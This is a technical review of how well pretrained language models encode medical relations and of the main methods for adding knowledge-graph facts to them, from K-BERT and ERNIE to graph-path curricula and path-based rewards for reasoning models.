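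## How well do pretrained models know the relations between medical concepts?

In 2021, the best medical language model in a large test supplied the missing half of a medical fact only about one time in fourteen. A different way of querying some of the same models produced several times as many correct answers, so part of the failure came from the tests. By 2025, general-purpose models usually recognised a medical fact when a question stated it, but often answered wrongly when they had to supply it themselves. A knowledge-graph triple adds little if a model already encodes the fact but fails to use it.

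### Three ways to test for a relation

The simplest test turns a triple into a sentence with a gap. *Improving Biomedical Pretrained Language Models with Knowledge* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "apraclonidine may prevent ___", made from a triple that links apraclonidine, an eye drug, to raised pressure in the eye. The model fills the gap without fine-tuning, and its answer counts as right if it matches the graph. Top-1 accuracy considers only the model's first answer, while top-5 accuracy accepts a match among its first five.

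A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model lacks the fact. Automatic templates can produce strange wording, such as "___ is noun form of hepatic". Long names are also difficult, because BERT learned to predict single tokens and has to get every piece of a longer name right. Only 2.6% of the answers are single tokens in the UMLS-based benchmark from *Rewire-then-Probe* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The graph may also lack a correct answer, which is then marked wrong. Right answers can mislead too, because a model can complete "has symptoms such as ___" with "pain" for every disease and sometimes be correct.

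Another test is to freeze the model and train a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal vectors. If the probe correctly predicts from the vectors for "antibiotics" and "infection" that one treats the other, the vectors contain information about that relation. The information may still be there if the probe fails, either in a form that a simple probe cannot use or in layers that the probe didn't receive. A powerful probe may succeed even if the vectors lack the information, by learning the relation from its own training examples.

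Researchers can also ask questions that require several facts, such as whether a dose is safe for a patient with kidney disease. A model may fail because it lacks one of the facts, cannot combine them, or interprets the question differently from the person who wrote it. For example, the models that Dai and colleagues fine-tuned could recall single facts but rarely combine them. So a low score on such questions is weak evidence that a model lacks the facts, unless the researchers also test each fact separately.

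### What the models of 2021 could fill in

Most systematic tests of what models know about medical relations date from 2019 to 2021 and used models about the size of BERT. BioBERT is BERT trained further on PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts. Bio-LM and PubMedBERT were also trained on PubMed, and their word-piece vocabularies come from it.

Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, introduced the BioLAMA benchmark. It has 49,000 triples with 36 relations from UMLS, Wikidata and the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, which covers chemicals, genes and diseases. They removed triples in which one entity's name contains the other's, such as "iron deficiency" and "iron".

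BERT, BioBERT and Bio-LM were tested with two kinds of prompt. The first was a sentence that experts wrote for each relation. The second was the same sentence after a program had adjusted its internal vectors using training triples. With the experts' sentences, average top-1 accuracy was 0.9% for BERT, 1.8% for BioBERT and 5.7% for Bio-LM. With the adjusted prompts, Bio-LM's top-1 accuracy rose to 7.3%, and its top-5 accuracy was 18.5%.

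The table compares Bio-LM with a strategy that ignores the drug or disease in the question and always gives the most common answer for that relation.

| Source of the facts | Most common answer | Bio-LM, top 1 | Bio-LM, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTD | 11.1% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| UMLS | 9.7% | 8.3% | 20.2% |
| Wikidata | 5.8% | 10.6% | 25.2% |

On two of the three sources, Bio-LM's first answer was right less often than the most common answer would have been. These results came from the adjusted prompts, which could have picked up common answers from the training triples.

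Sung and colleagues noticed that Bio-LM often gave the same few answers, such as "headache" and "pain" for symptoms. To measure this prompt bias, they compared how often the model gave each answer first with the probability it gave that answer when the subject of the question was hidden. For example, "pain" might be the first answer for 20 of 100 diseases (20%) and have a probability of 30% when the disease is hidden. Prompt bias is the correlation between the two figures across all answers, and it was above 0.6 for every language model they tested.

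Combined with such low accuracy, the high correlation suggests that many answers came from the template. A high correlation isn't always a fault, since pain is a common symptom and a doctor who couldn't see the name of the disease might guess it too. BERT had the highest prompt bias, which explains one of its apparent strengths. Its accuracy changed least when Sung and colleagues replaced the subject with a synonym, because a model whose answers depend little on the subject won't be affected by the change.

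Yuan and colleagues tested a much wider range of relations, with 143,771 questions on 922 relations in UMLS. They separated questions that contain their own answer, such as "___ has form tacrolimus monohydrate", from those that don't. Averaged over relations, SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, had a correct answer among its first five for 13.9% of the questions that contained the answer and 1.0% of the others. The figures for KeBioLM, their own model trained with UMLS entities, were 14.0% and 1.5%. Copying part of the question was evidently much easier than recalling a fact.

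KeBioLM's small lead may come from PubMedBERT, the model it started from, rather than from facts it learned from UMLS. Yuan and colleagues couldn't test PubMedBERT because the released version lacked the layer that predicts missing words. The scoring also penalised reasonable answers. For "___ may prevent tetanus", KeBioLM answered "vaccination", but the answer in UMLS was "tetanus toxoid", the vaccine's active ingredient.

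### Getting more answers from the same models

Meng and colleagues suspected that fill-in-the-blank tests underestimated what models knew. Their benchmark, MedLAMA, has 19,000 questions on 19 UMLS relations that experts had checked. When tested with existing methods, the best model's first ten answers included a correct one for only 3.0% of the questions.

Their alternative, Contrastive-Probe, avoids filling gaps one token at a time. It takes 10,000 sentences from PubMed, cuts each in half and trains the model briefly to match the halves. For the first half of sentence $i$, with vector $q_i$, the loss is:

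$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(q_i, a_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(q_i, x_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the vector for the second half of the same sentence, and the $x_j$ are vectors for the sentence halves in the same training batch. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss separates close matches from distant ones. This training takes less than a minute on two graphics cards. For each question, the trained model then ranks all the medical names in the benchmark by how close their vectors are to the question's vector.

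| Model | Older ranking method, top 10 | Contrastive-Probe, top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| BioBERT | 3.0% | 15.5% |
| BlueBERT | 1.4% | 19.9% |
| PubMedBERT | – | 24.3% |

Both methods choose from names in the graph, so the gain doesn't come from giving the model a list of possible answers. Training on 10,000 random sentences for under a minute is also unlikely to have taught the models so many facts, and Meng and colleagues got similar results with sentences from Wikipedia. The models must already have encoded much of this information, which the older method failed to recover.

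Contrastive-Probe isn't always better than ordinary gap-filling. On BioLAMA's Wikidata facts, BioBERT's top-5 accuracy was 11.2% with gap-filling and 4.5% with Contrastive-Probe. A single test can therefore give only a lower limit on what a model knows, and the best test for one set of relations may work poorly for another.

Incomplete answer keys lower the scores further. A cell biologist checked 150 answers that PubMedBERT gave to 15 questions. Only 13 matched UMLS, but the biologist judged another 20 to be perfect answers that UMLS didn't list. This is a small sample with one judge, but it suggests that scoring against UMLS could miss more than half of the correct answers.

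### Relations in frozen vectors

Medical pretraining might make the relation between a drug and a disease easier to detect in a model's vectors. In *Probing Biomedical Embeddings from Language Models*, Jin, Cohen and colleagues (2019) tested this on the sentence pairs in MedNLI. They found 78 word pairs that pointed to entailment, such as "antibiotics" in the first sentence and "infection" in the second. Each word pair linked a disease and a symptom, a disease and a drug, a number and its meaning, or two synonyms.

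They processed the two sentences separately with a frozen model and used a small trained layer to combine the vectors of each word pair into a relation vector. They then checked how often the nearest relation vectors were of the same type, which was 42.1% of the time with BioBERT and 42.5% with BERT. Choosing neighbours at random from the other pairs would give about 25%, so both models represented something about the relations, but BioBERT's medical training did not improve the result. For diseases and drugs, BioBERT scored 17.9%, close to the 16% expected by chance, though this group had only 13 pairs.

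BioBERT scored 47.1% against BERT's 43.3% when the models received both sentences together. It also led by 70.1% to 67.6% when the probe labeled whole MedNLI pairs and the models received the sentences separately. The medical training had therefore helped, although the first comparison did not show it.

BioELMo, an older type of network trained on PubMed, scored 57.5% in the nearest-neighbour test, far above BioBERT. But fine-tuned BioBERT scored 81.7% on MedNLI, while a full system built on BioELMo scored 78.2%. How easily a probe finds relations in a model's frozen vectors does not reliably predict how well the model will use those relations after fine-tuning.

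### Does fine-tuning erase medical knowledge?

*Transformers and the Representation of Biomedical Background Knowledge* (Wysocki, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) compared models before and after fine-tuning on facts about cancer genetics. The facts came from CIViC, a database in which experts record how gene variants affect a tumour's response to drugs. In one task, BioBERT and a similar model, BioMegatron, classified pairs, such as a drug and a gene variant, as belonging together or not.

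To test how fine-tuning affected the models' background knowledge, Wysocki and colleagues clustered the models' vectors for genes, variants and drugs. A cluster's homogeneity is the share of its members that belong to its most common type, so a cluster of 40 drugs and 10 genes scores 0.8. Average homogeneity fell from 0.940 to 0.726 for BioBERT and from 0.911 to 0.758 for BioMegatron. Before fine-tuning, even ordinary BERT scored 0.883.

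Clustering measures whether a model separates drugs from genes, which is much more basic than knowing which drug works against which mutation. Mixed clusters also don't prove that a model has lost the information. In a second task, the models had to predict whether a tumour with a given variant would resist a drug or respond to it. Fine-tuning on this task left BioMegatron with one large cluster that mixed all the types (homogeneity 0.380), but a simple probe could still identify the types almost as well as before. BioBERT seems more likely to have lost information in the first task, because its probe accuracy also fell, to below that of ordinary BERT.

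In the same experiments, the models used a shortcut. Some drugs appear mostly in true pairs, so a model can label a pair from the drug's name alone. For drugs with 15 true pairs in the training data, BioBERT misclassified fewer than 10% of the true test pairs but more than 70% of the false ones. When Wysocki and colleagues removed test pairs containing names that nearly always had the same label, BioBERT's AUC for drugs and variants fell from 0.834 to 0.590, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

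Pretraining helped more in the second task. On a similarly balanced test, BioBERT scored 0.806 and BioMegatron 0.826, compared with 0.753 for a simple method that had no pretraining and could use only patterns in the training data. Some useful knowledge from pretraining had evidently survived fine-tuning. But on 16 well-established relations, BioBERT scored 0.75, the same as the simple method, and BioMegatron scored only slightly higher, at 0.78.

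### Clinical shorthand and false claims

Hospital notes are mostly private, so general language models are pretrained on few of them. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether models could still understand the abbreviations in such notes. In its MedLingo test, models must give the meaning of 100 abbreviations from MIMIC-IV discharge notes, with as little context as possible.

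The original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA got 54% right, and the 65-billion-parameter version got 71%. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, reached 83%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, reached 96%. Claude's score suggests that abbreviations like these are no longer a major obstacle for strong models.

Models whose training data is known did better on abbreviations that appeared more often in that data, but abbreviations that are common in hospital notes may be rare online. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurs 10,766 times in MIMIC-IV discharge notes, but Jia and colleagues estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma, a public pretraining collection of 2.3 trillion tokens, use it in this sense. "GBM" (glioblastoma, a brain cancer) occurs only 1,824 times in the notes but in about 204,000 Dolma documents. A model could have learned a great deal about a condition and still fail a question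 about it because the note used an abbreviation that was rare in its training data.

Jia and colleagues also examined 12 disputed or debunked associations, such as vaccines and autism. They asked models directly whether one thing causes the other, and used leading questions that assumed it does. A notable share of the pretraining documents on these topics supported the false claims, and models sometimes repeated them. Counting how often "vaccine" and "autism" appear together wouldn't show whether documents support the claim, because documents that refute it also contain both words.

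### Recognising a fact and applying it

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested six models' knowledge of medical facts separately from their ability to use them. The models, which included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, judged statements about clinical descriptions using the same three labels as MedNLI.

In one item, a woman with severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin, a diabetes drug, twice a day. The statement to be labelled is that this will improve her blood sugar, lower her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys in the long term. The expected label is "contradiction" because the dose is dangerous for her. A separate true-or-false question tests whether the model knows that the dose is contraindicated because her kidney disease greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

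The table averages the published results over the six models and two styles of prompt.

| What the model must do | Accuracy on the task | Accuracy on the knowledge check |
|---|---|---|
| Tell an association from a cause | 46% | 93% |
| Judge a drug, dose and patient together | 5% | 96% |
| Weigh a stated diagnosis against the evidence | 24% | 93% |
| Judge which risk is most serious | 9% | 86% |

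Jullien and colleagues conclude that models have the facts but lack the internal structure needed to apply them. They report that models scored 92% overall on the knowledge checks and 25% overall on the tasks, although their detailed task results average 21%.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Each knowledge check includes the relevant fact, so the model only has to recognise it, and guessing would score 50%. On the main tasks, most models scored below the 33% expected from guessing randomly among three labels. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, beat o3 on three of the four tasks. It seems unlikely that a much weaker model would reason better about clinical risk, so the stronger models may have interpreted the labels differently.

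The benchmark partly justifies this. Its template labels the claim that a drug works as a contradiction when the trial had no comparison group. But such a trial leaves open whether the drug works, and the paper's own discussion treats "neutral" as the correct answer. The metformin item has a similar problem, since the drug could lower the woman's blood sugar and still be unsafe for her.

The models' explanations provide better evidence of a real failure. One answer to the metformin item discussed the drug's usual benefits without mentioning the danger to this patient, although models nearly always recognised the danger when asked about it directly. But each task had only ten items, so the benchmark is more reliable for finding examples of the problem than for measuring how common it is.

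### Reading a graph without making a diagnosis

*Surface Cues Over Structure* (Roy and Saifuddin, 2026) tests newer models on brain connectivity graphs included in the prompt. Each graph describes one person's brain scan, with 116 regions as nodes and links between regions whose activity rises and falls together. The study used scans from 768 people, 280 of whom had ADHD.

GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of the six models, could read the graphs well. It correctly identified the most strongly connected pairs of brain networks for 97.8% of people and the most connected regions for 77.2%. An answer counted as correct if at least 60% of the list was right. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 86.7% and 40.0%, and the four smaller models usually did much worse.

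Giving Luna the graph didn't help it diagnose ADHD. When the prompt identified regions only by number, Luna correctly classified 36% of people with ADHD and 67% of those without, an average of 51%, where chance is 50%. When Roy and Saifuddin rescaled the connection strengths and wrote the region names beside them, it correctly classified 97% of people with ADHD but only 3% of the others. The average was 50%, so the new format led Luna to diagnose ADHD more often without making it more accurate overall.

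Next, they altered each person's list of highly connected regions. If the models were using medical knowledge about ADHD, changes involving brain networks linked to the condition should have had a different effect from random changes. Only 5 of 36 comparisons showed a significant difference. The models' explanations were also inconsistent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash described one person's nearly disconnected attention network as part of a healthy pattern, but treated the same value in another person as a sign of ADHD.

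These results don't show that the models lack medical knowledge. Roy and Saifuddin kept only the strongest tenth of each person's positive connections, which may not be enough information for a diagnosis, and they didn't train an ordinary classifier on the same graphs to check. The contradictory explanations are more informative, because they show a model using the same evidence to support opposite conclusions.

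### Which old limits are gone?

Strong models have largely overcome two technical limits of the BERT era. They can write names of any length, and they understand most clinical shorthand. General-purpose models also no longer need specialised medical pretraining to compete with medical models. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro did better than BioGPT, a biomedical model, with and without access to a graph.

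With access to a graph, each model translated a question into a database query, and the graph supplied the facts. GPT-5.1 answered 95% of the questions that needed one fact and 88% of those that needed several, while BioGPT's accuracy fell from 80% to 45%. This shows that GPT-5.1 can work out which relations a question involves and how to connect them, which is different from remembering the facts. The figures are approximate, because the test had only 150 questions and some percentages don't correspond to a whole number of questions (95% of 50 is 47.5).

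Models still have trouble with the exact meaning and direction of a relation. In *GraphMERT* (2025), a language model extracting triples from medical text with UMLS relations often replaced a relation's official meaning with its own looser one. It also systematically reversed some triples, as if cancer treated cyclophosphamide. Adding several examples to the prompt didn't reliably correct these errors. Such a model may know that two concepts are related without representing precisely how.

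It is unclear whether today's best models still guess answers from the template. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies repeated BioLAMA's test, which hides the subject, and none tested the strongest models of late 2026. Scores on medical exams such as MedQA can't show whether they do, because answer options and drug names often contain clues (a name ending in "-vir" usually belongs to an antiviral).

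A knowledge graph is therefore likely to add most where a fact is rare in pretraining text or where the exact relation matters, such as whether a drug treats a condition or is dangerous for patients who have it. For common facts, a strong model may need help applying what it already knows, and repeating the fact may not help with that.

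## How is a knowledge graph put into a language model?

Researchers have tried seven main ways of giving a language model the facts in a knowledge graph. Most designs from 2019 to 2023 extended BERT or other small models and are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 and 2026, several teams used graphs to write training text for models that reason step by step, or to reward such models when their reasoning followed a path through the graph.

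The invented note "Denies drinks. Cocaine socially." shows how the methods differ. The note doesn't say that cocaine is an illicit drug, but a graph might supply that fact as the triple (cocaine, `is_a`, illicit drug). Nearly all the methods rely on entity linking, which here means matching the word "cocaine" to the right node. This is harder if the clinician writes "coke", which can also mean a soft drink.

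### Writing the triple into the sentence

*K-BERT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) inserted triples directly into the input. A program finds the entity names in a sentence, looks up their triples and places each triple after its entity's name. The note becomes "Denies drinks. Cocaine `is_a` illicit drug socially." It contains the missing fact, but it is no longer a normal sentence, and "socially" is separated from the word it describes.

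K-BERT corrects this with position codes and a mask. BERT adds a position code to each word's vector, because the network would otherwise treat the text as an unordered set of words. K-BERT numbers the original words as if the triple weren't there, and numbers the added words by counting on from the entity.

In each layer, a transformer updates every word's vector using information from other words, a process called attention. K-BERT uses a mask to restrict attention, so the words added from the knowledge graph exchange information only with one another and with the entity they describe.

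| Word | Position code | Other words it can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0 | Denies, drinks, cocaine, socially |
| Denies | 1 | start marker, drinks, cocaine, socially |
| drinks | 2 | start marker, Denies, cocaine, socially |
| cocaine | 3 | all of them |
| `is_a` | 4 | cocaine, illicit, drug |
| illicit | 5 | cocaine, `is_a`, drug |
| drug | 6 | cocaine, `is_a`, illicit |
| socially | 4 | start marker, Denies, drinks, cocaine |

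In the formula for attention, the mask is a table $M$ with a 0 for each permitted pair of words and $-\infty$ for each blocked pair:

$$S = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top} + M}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The matrix $QK^{\top}$ holds a score for how strongly each word draws on each other word, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each vector compared. The softmax turns a score of $-\infty$ into a weight of exactly zero.

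The classification head uses the vector of the start marker, which cannot receive information directly from the added words "illicit" and "drug". Instead, "cocaine" receives information from those words in one layer, and the start marker receives it from "cocaine" in the next.

In principle, this method lets a model use any fact in the graph, including one that an editor adds after training. Liu and colleagues used the graph during and after fine-tuning but not in pretraining, because constantly pairing two names would make their vectors almost identical.

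If the program links "coke" to the soft drink instead of cocaine, it adds a false description of what the patient takes to the text the model reads. Correct triples can also distract the model. For example, a graph may list cocaine's legal use as a local anaesthetic. Liu and colleagues call this knowledge noise. In choosing the best answer to a legal question, K-BERT without its mask did worse than BERT with no graph.

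The main medical test was to find medical terms in Chinese hospital records. BERT scored 92.5 on F1, which combines the share of terms a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. K-BERT scored 94.2 with a graph of 13,864 medical triples and 93.8 with a general encyclopedia graph. The medical graph sorts terms into symptoms, diseases, body parts and treatments, so it works almost like a dictionary for this task. Adding a graph made little difference in classifying the sentiment of reviews.

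### Mixing entity vectors with word vectors

ERNIE, also from 2019, leaves the sentence unchanged and adds information to the vectors inside the model. It starts with TransE, an older method that gives every entity and relation in a graph its own vector. TransE adjusts the vectors until the head plus the relation lands close to the tail:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{cocaine}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{is\_a}} \approx \mathbf{v}_{\text{illicit drug}}$$

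Heroin has the same relation to the same node, so its vector should end up near cocaine's.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, passed the text through six ordinary transformer layers and then through six layers that combine words with entities. For word $j$ and its linked entity $k$, each of these upper layers computes:

$$h_j = \sigma(\tilde{W}_t \tilde{w}_j + \tilde{W}_e \tilde{e}_k + \tilde{b})$$

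$$w_j = \sigma(W_t h_j + b_t), \qquad e_k = \sigma(W_e h_j + b_e)$$

$\tilde{w}_j$ is the 768-number vector for the word "cocaine" in this note, and $\tilde{e}_k$ is the 100-number vector for the cocaine node. The tables $\tilde{W}_t$ and $\tilde{W}_e$ convert them to the same length so that the layer can add them. The $b$ terms are adjustable constants, and $\sigma$ is a function that lets the network learn more than straight-line relationships. The second line produces a new word vector and a new entity vector for the next layer. "Socially" has no linked entity, so the layer drops the middle term.

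The TransE vectors stay fixed while the rest of the model learns to use them. During pretraining on Wikipedia, a program hides 15% of the links between words and entities and replaces another 5% with random entities. The model must pick the right entity from those in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues designed this task partly to make the model tolerate linking errors, since a wrong link would add, for example, the vector for a soft drink to a note about a drug user.

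ERNIE could help with drugs whose names seldom appear in text by teaching a model that they resemble common ones. It is less suited to teaching a specific relation, such as that cocaine is an illicit drug, because it receives only a vector for cocaine's position among millions of other entities. K-BERT's input includes the relation in words ("is_a illicit drug").

On FIGER, a test of sorting entities into 113 types, ERNIE got 57.2% of the examples exactly right and BERT got 52.0%. On FewRel, a test of naming the relation between two entities in a sentence, ERNIE's F1 was 88.3 and BERT's was 84.9. FewRel comes from Wikidata, which also supplied ERNIE's vectors, so Zhang and colleagues removed the tested facts before pretraining. ERNIE's FewRel score dropped to 85.8 without entity vectors as input. On TACRED, a similar test, ERNIE scored 68.0 and BERT scored 66.0, and the two performed about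 equally on a set of general language tasks. *Entity-Enriched Neural Models for Clinical Question Answering* (2020) applies the same design to questions about patients' records, using a program called MetaMap to find the medical entities.

### Changing what the model predicts in pretraining

When BERT's pretraining hides a word, only that exact word counts as correct. If the hidden word is "lungs", the model gets no credit for "pulmonary". Michalopoulos, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *UmlsBERT*, changed the target so that every word for the same UMLS concept counts, which here means "lung", "lungs" and "pulmonary". The loss becomes:

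$$L = -\sum_i \left[ h'_i \log y_i + (1 - h'_i)\log(1 - y_i) \right]$$

For each word $i$ in the vocabulary, $y_i$ is the model's probability for that word, and $h'_i$ is 1 if the word shares a concept with the hidden one and 0 if it doesn't. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward wrong words and is presumably a misprint.)

If UMLS lists "coke" as a name for cocaine, UmlsBERT is trained to accept either word when one of them is hidden. The model could then learn to treat them alike, so fine-tuning on notes that contain "cocaine" would also help with notes that contain "coke". But the triple (cocaine, `is_a`, illicit drug) isn't used in this training, because UmlsBERT doesn't use the relations between concepts. The closest substitute is an extra vector that represents which of 44 broad UMLS categories a medical word belongs to, such as "Body Part, Organ, or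 Organ Component" for "heart".

A linking error here can teach the model a false synonym, and correcting the database afterwards won't remove it from the parameters.

UmlsBERT scored 83.0% on MedNLI's clinical sentence pairs, compared with 82.2% for BioBERT and 81.2% for Bio_ClinicalBERT, the model UmlsBERT started from. The difference between UmlsBERT and Bio_ClinicalBERT is about 26 correct answers out of 1,422. However, UmlsBERT also had a million more training steps on hospital notes, and Michalopoulos and colleagues did not give Bio_ClinicalBERT the same extra training with ordinary targets.

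Yuan and colleagues combined new training targets with entity vectors in KeBioLM. Its loss is the sum of three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{hidden words}} + L_{\text{entity detection}} + L_{\text{entity linking}}$$

After eight layers, the model marks where each medical name begins and ends and compares the name with the entity vectors. It keeps the 100 nearest entities, gives each a weight $a_j$ according to its similarity, and adds the weighted average to the vector $h$ of each word in the name:

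$$h^* = h + W_e \sum_j a_j e_j + b_e$$

KeBioLM then processes the result through four more layers. The vector added for an ambiguous word such as "coke" could be 70% from cocaine and 30% from the soft drink, which limits the damage from a wrong guess. However, another program, ScispaCy, supplied the 660 million linked names used to train KeBioLM, so KeBioLM could learn ScispaCy's recurring mistakes.

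KeBioLM started from PubMedBERT and raised its average F1 from 86.3 to 87.1 on five tests of finding medical names and from 80.6 to 81.2 on three tests of identifying relations. On drug interactions, F1 fell from 82.4 to 81.9. KeBioLM uses the relations in UMLS only to set the starting values of its entity vectors, through TransE. When Yuan and colleagues used random starting values instead, the average on the relation tests was 80.0.

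### Running a graph network beside the language model

A graph neural network is a neural network whose connections follow the links of a graph. In a hybrid system, a program finds the entities in the text and selects the part of the knowledge graph around them. The graph neural network processes that part while the language model processes the text.

Each node starts with a vector and updates it using its neighbours. One common form of the update is:

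$$v_i' = \sigma\left(W_0 v_i + \sum_{(j,r)} W_r v_j\right)$$

The sum runs over every neighbour $j$ of node $i$, and $W_r$ is a separate table of weights for each relation $r$. After one round, the vector for cocaine includes information from "illicit drug". After two rounds, it also includes information from the other neighbours of "illicit drug". The system then combines the graph network's output with the language model's vector for the note, for example by concatenating the two vectors before the classification head.

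Separate weights for each relation let the network distinguish "treats" from "causes", and repeated rounds let it combine facts several links apart. This keeps more of the graph's structure than a single entity vector does. But if the program matches a word to the wrong entity, it also selects the wrong neighbourhood. If it takes "coke" for the soft drink, for example, every round spreads information about drinks.

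*Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025) calls the success of such hybrids incremental and attributes their limits to the small networks they rely on. The paper proposes a rival method that generates training text from the graph.

### Turning the graph into training text

Templates can turn triples into questions and answers as well as plain sentences. The example about cocaine might become the question "What kind of substance is cocaine?" with the answer "An illicit drug." The model then learns by ordinary fine-tuning, with no change to its design.

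In *ClinicalGPT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) wrote 100,000 question-answer pairs in this way from three Chinese medical graphs. They mixed these with hospital records, patient conversations, forum answers and exam questions, and used them to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model BLOOM-7B. The resulting model averaged 37.6% accuracy across four categories of a Chinese medical exam, compared with 25.7% for a version of BLOOM-7B fine-tuned on general instructions. The training data included questions from the same exam, so the gain can't be attributed to the graphs alone.

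Templates teach facts in isolation, and models often fail to combine facts they learned separately. More recent work therefore generates text from paths, in which the tail of one triple is the head of the next. This trains the model to connect facts as well as recall them.

*MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) started from existing medical questions with known answers. GPT-4o picked out the entities in each question and answer, and a program matched them to nodes in PrimeKG. The program looked for an exact match first, then for a very similar name. If it found neither, GPT-4o chose the node. The program then found the shortest paths between the question's nodes and the answer's nodes, and GPT-4o selected the relevant paths and wrote an explanation based on them. In one example, the path connects difficulty walking to medulloblastoma, a brain tumour, through ataxia (poor coordination).

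As a final check, GPT-4o had to answer each question using only the explanation. Removing explanations that led to a wrong answer left 32,682 of about 45,000 examples, though some of these may still contain false statements. Linking can also lose detail. In the medulloblastoma example, "bilateral optic disc swelling" became the vaguer "Abnormality of the optic disc".

Wu and colleagues compared their data with the HuatuoGPT-o1 dataset, about 20,000 examples of medical reasoning that GPT-4o wrote without a knowledge graph. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight sets of scores from medical benchmarks.

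| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 45.8% | 36.1% |
| Reasoning written without a graph | 49.9% | 42.1% |
| Reasoning based on graph paths | 51.2% | 44.7% |

Reasoning written without a graph achieved about three-quarters of the gain for Llama and 70% for Mistral. The larger number of examples could partly explain the remaining difference. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, the data written without a graph worked better for both models.

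### Using the graph as a curriculum

Dedhia and colleagues started from the graph instead of existing questions. Their program follows paths of one to three steps (hops) through a graph based on UMLS, favouring starting nodes it has seldom used. Gemini 2.0 Flash turns each path into a multiple-choice question about a patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the path in its prompt, writes out the reasoning. Qwen 2.5-72B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also wrote the question, must then both approve the result.

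One possible path is that diabetes predisposes people to kidney disease, which causes anaemia. The question might describe a tired patient with diabetes but omit the kidney disease, which the model must infer.

This method needs no entity linking to find the path, because the program starts from nodes. The difficulty is that two true triples can form a chain that means very little. Dedhia and colleagues found that paths of more than three hops often had this problem, so they limited the training questions to three hops.

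The researchers fine-tuned QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 24,000 of these questions. The test, ICD-Bench, contains 3,675 questions from the same graph, with paths of two to five hops. Of these, 450 have four hops and 225 have five. The program excluded any training question with exactly the same path as a test question, but allowed paths to share individual triples.

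The resulting model, QwQ-Med-3, beat the original and other open models by 10% to 20% on ICD-Bench. On four- and five-hop questions, which were longer than any in training, QwQ-Med-3 continued to do well while the original model's performance dropped sharply. QwQ-Med-3 also got about half of the hardest questions right, while the original got almost none. But Dedhia and colleagues defined the hardest questions as those the original usually got wrong, so the original was bound to score low on them.

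Path length mattered more than the number of questions. With 8,000 training questions, three-hop paths worked better than one-hop paths, and an even mix of one, two and three hops worked better still. Expanding the mix to 24,000 questions improved results further, but by less.

Results outside the graph were less consistent. When the models answered each question once, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 76.0% on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, and from 69.3% to 71.0% on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. It fell from 85.6% to 82.7% on MedQA.

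### Rewarding reasoning that follows a path

A path can also help to score what a model writes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, gave 0.1 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and added a reward for mentioning the entities on the path:

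$$R_{\text{path}} = \min\left(1.2 \times \frac{|T(r) \cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|} + 0.3 \times I,\ 1.5\right)$$

$T(P)$ is the set of words in the names of the path's entities, and $T(r)$ is the set of words in the model's reasoning. $I$ is 1 if the two sets share at least two words and 0 otherwise. A further penalty discourages repetition.

For the cocaine triple, the path words are "cocaine", "illicit" and "drug". Reasoning that includes "cocaine is an illicit drug" matches all three and gets the maximum of 1.5. So does reasoning that includes "cocaine is not an illicit drug", because the formula ignores the relation and any negation. The paper's summary of the algorithm describes checking whole triples, but the formula counts only words. Word matching also fails to link synonyms, so correct reasoning about "coke" gets no credit for "cocaine".

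Whether the answer is correct usually affects the total reward more than the path does. A wrong answer can score higher than a right one only if its path reward is more than 1.1 points higher, which can happen only if the right answer mentions very few of the path's words. The path reward therefore mainly ranks two right answers or two wrong ones. Kansal and Jha generated only two answers per question, and their method rescales the rewards within each pair, so only the order of the two scores matters.

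In principle, reinforcement learning trains the model to bring relevant intermediate concepts into its reasoning. It is poor at teaching new facts, because the model has to produce a good answer before training can reinforce it. With an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, reinforcement learning alone reached at most 70.2% on ICD-Bench, slightly below the 70.9% from fine-tuning on worked solutions.

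Kansal and Jha fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 19,660 path-based questions and then trained it with rewards on another 5,000. All the questions had one to three hops. The resulting model scored 83.6% on ICD-Bench, compared with 76.0% for a model fine-tuned on all 24,660 questions without rewards. The gain was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions (25 more correct answers out of 225).

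The tests on the 8-billion-parameter model separate the two rewards:

| Training | Accuracy on ICD-Bench |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 70.9% |
| Then answer reward only | 79.5% |
| Then path reward only | 79.3% |
| Then both | 82.2% |

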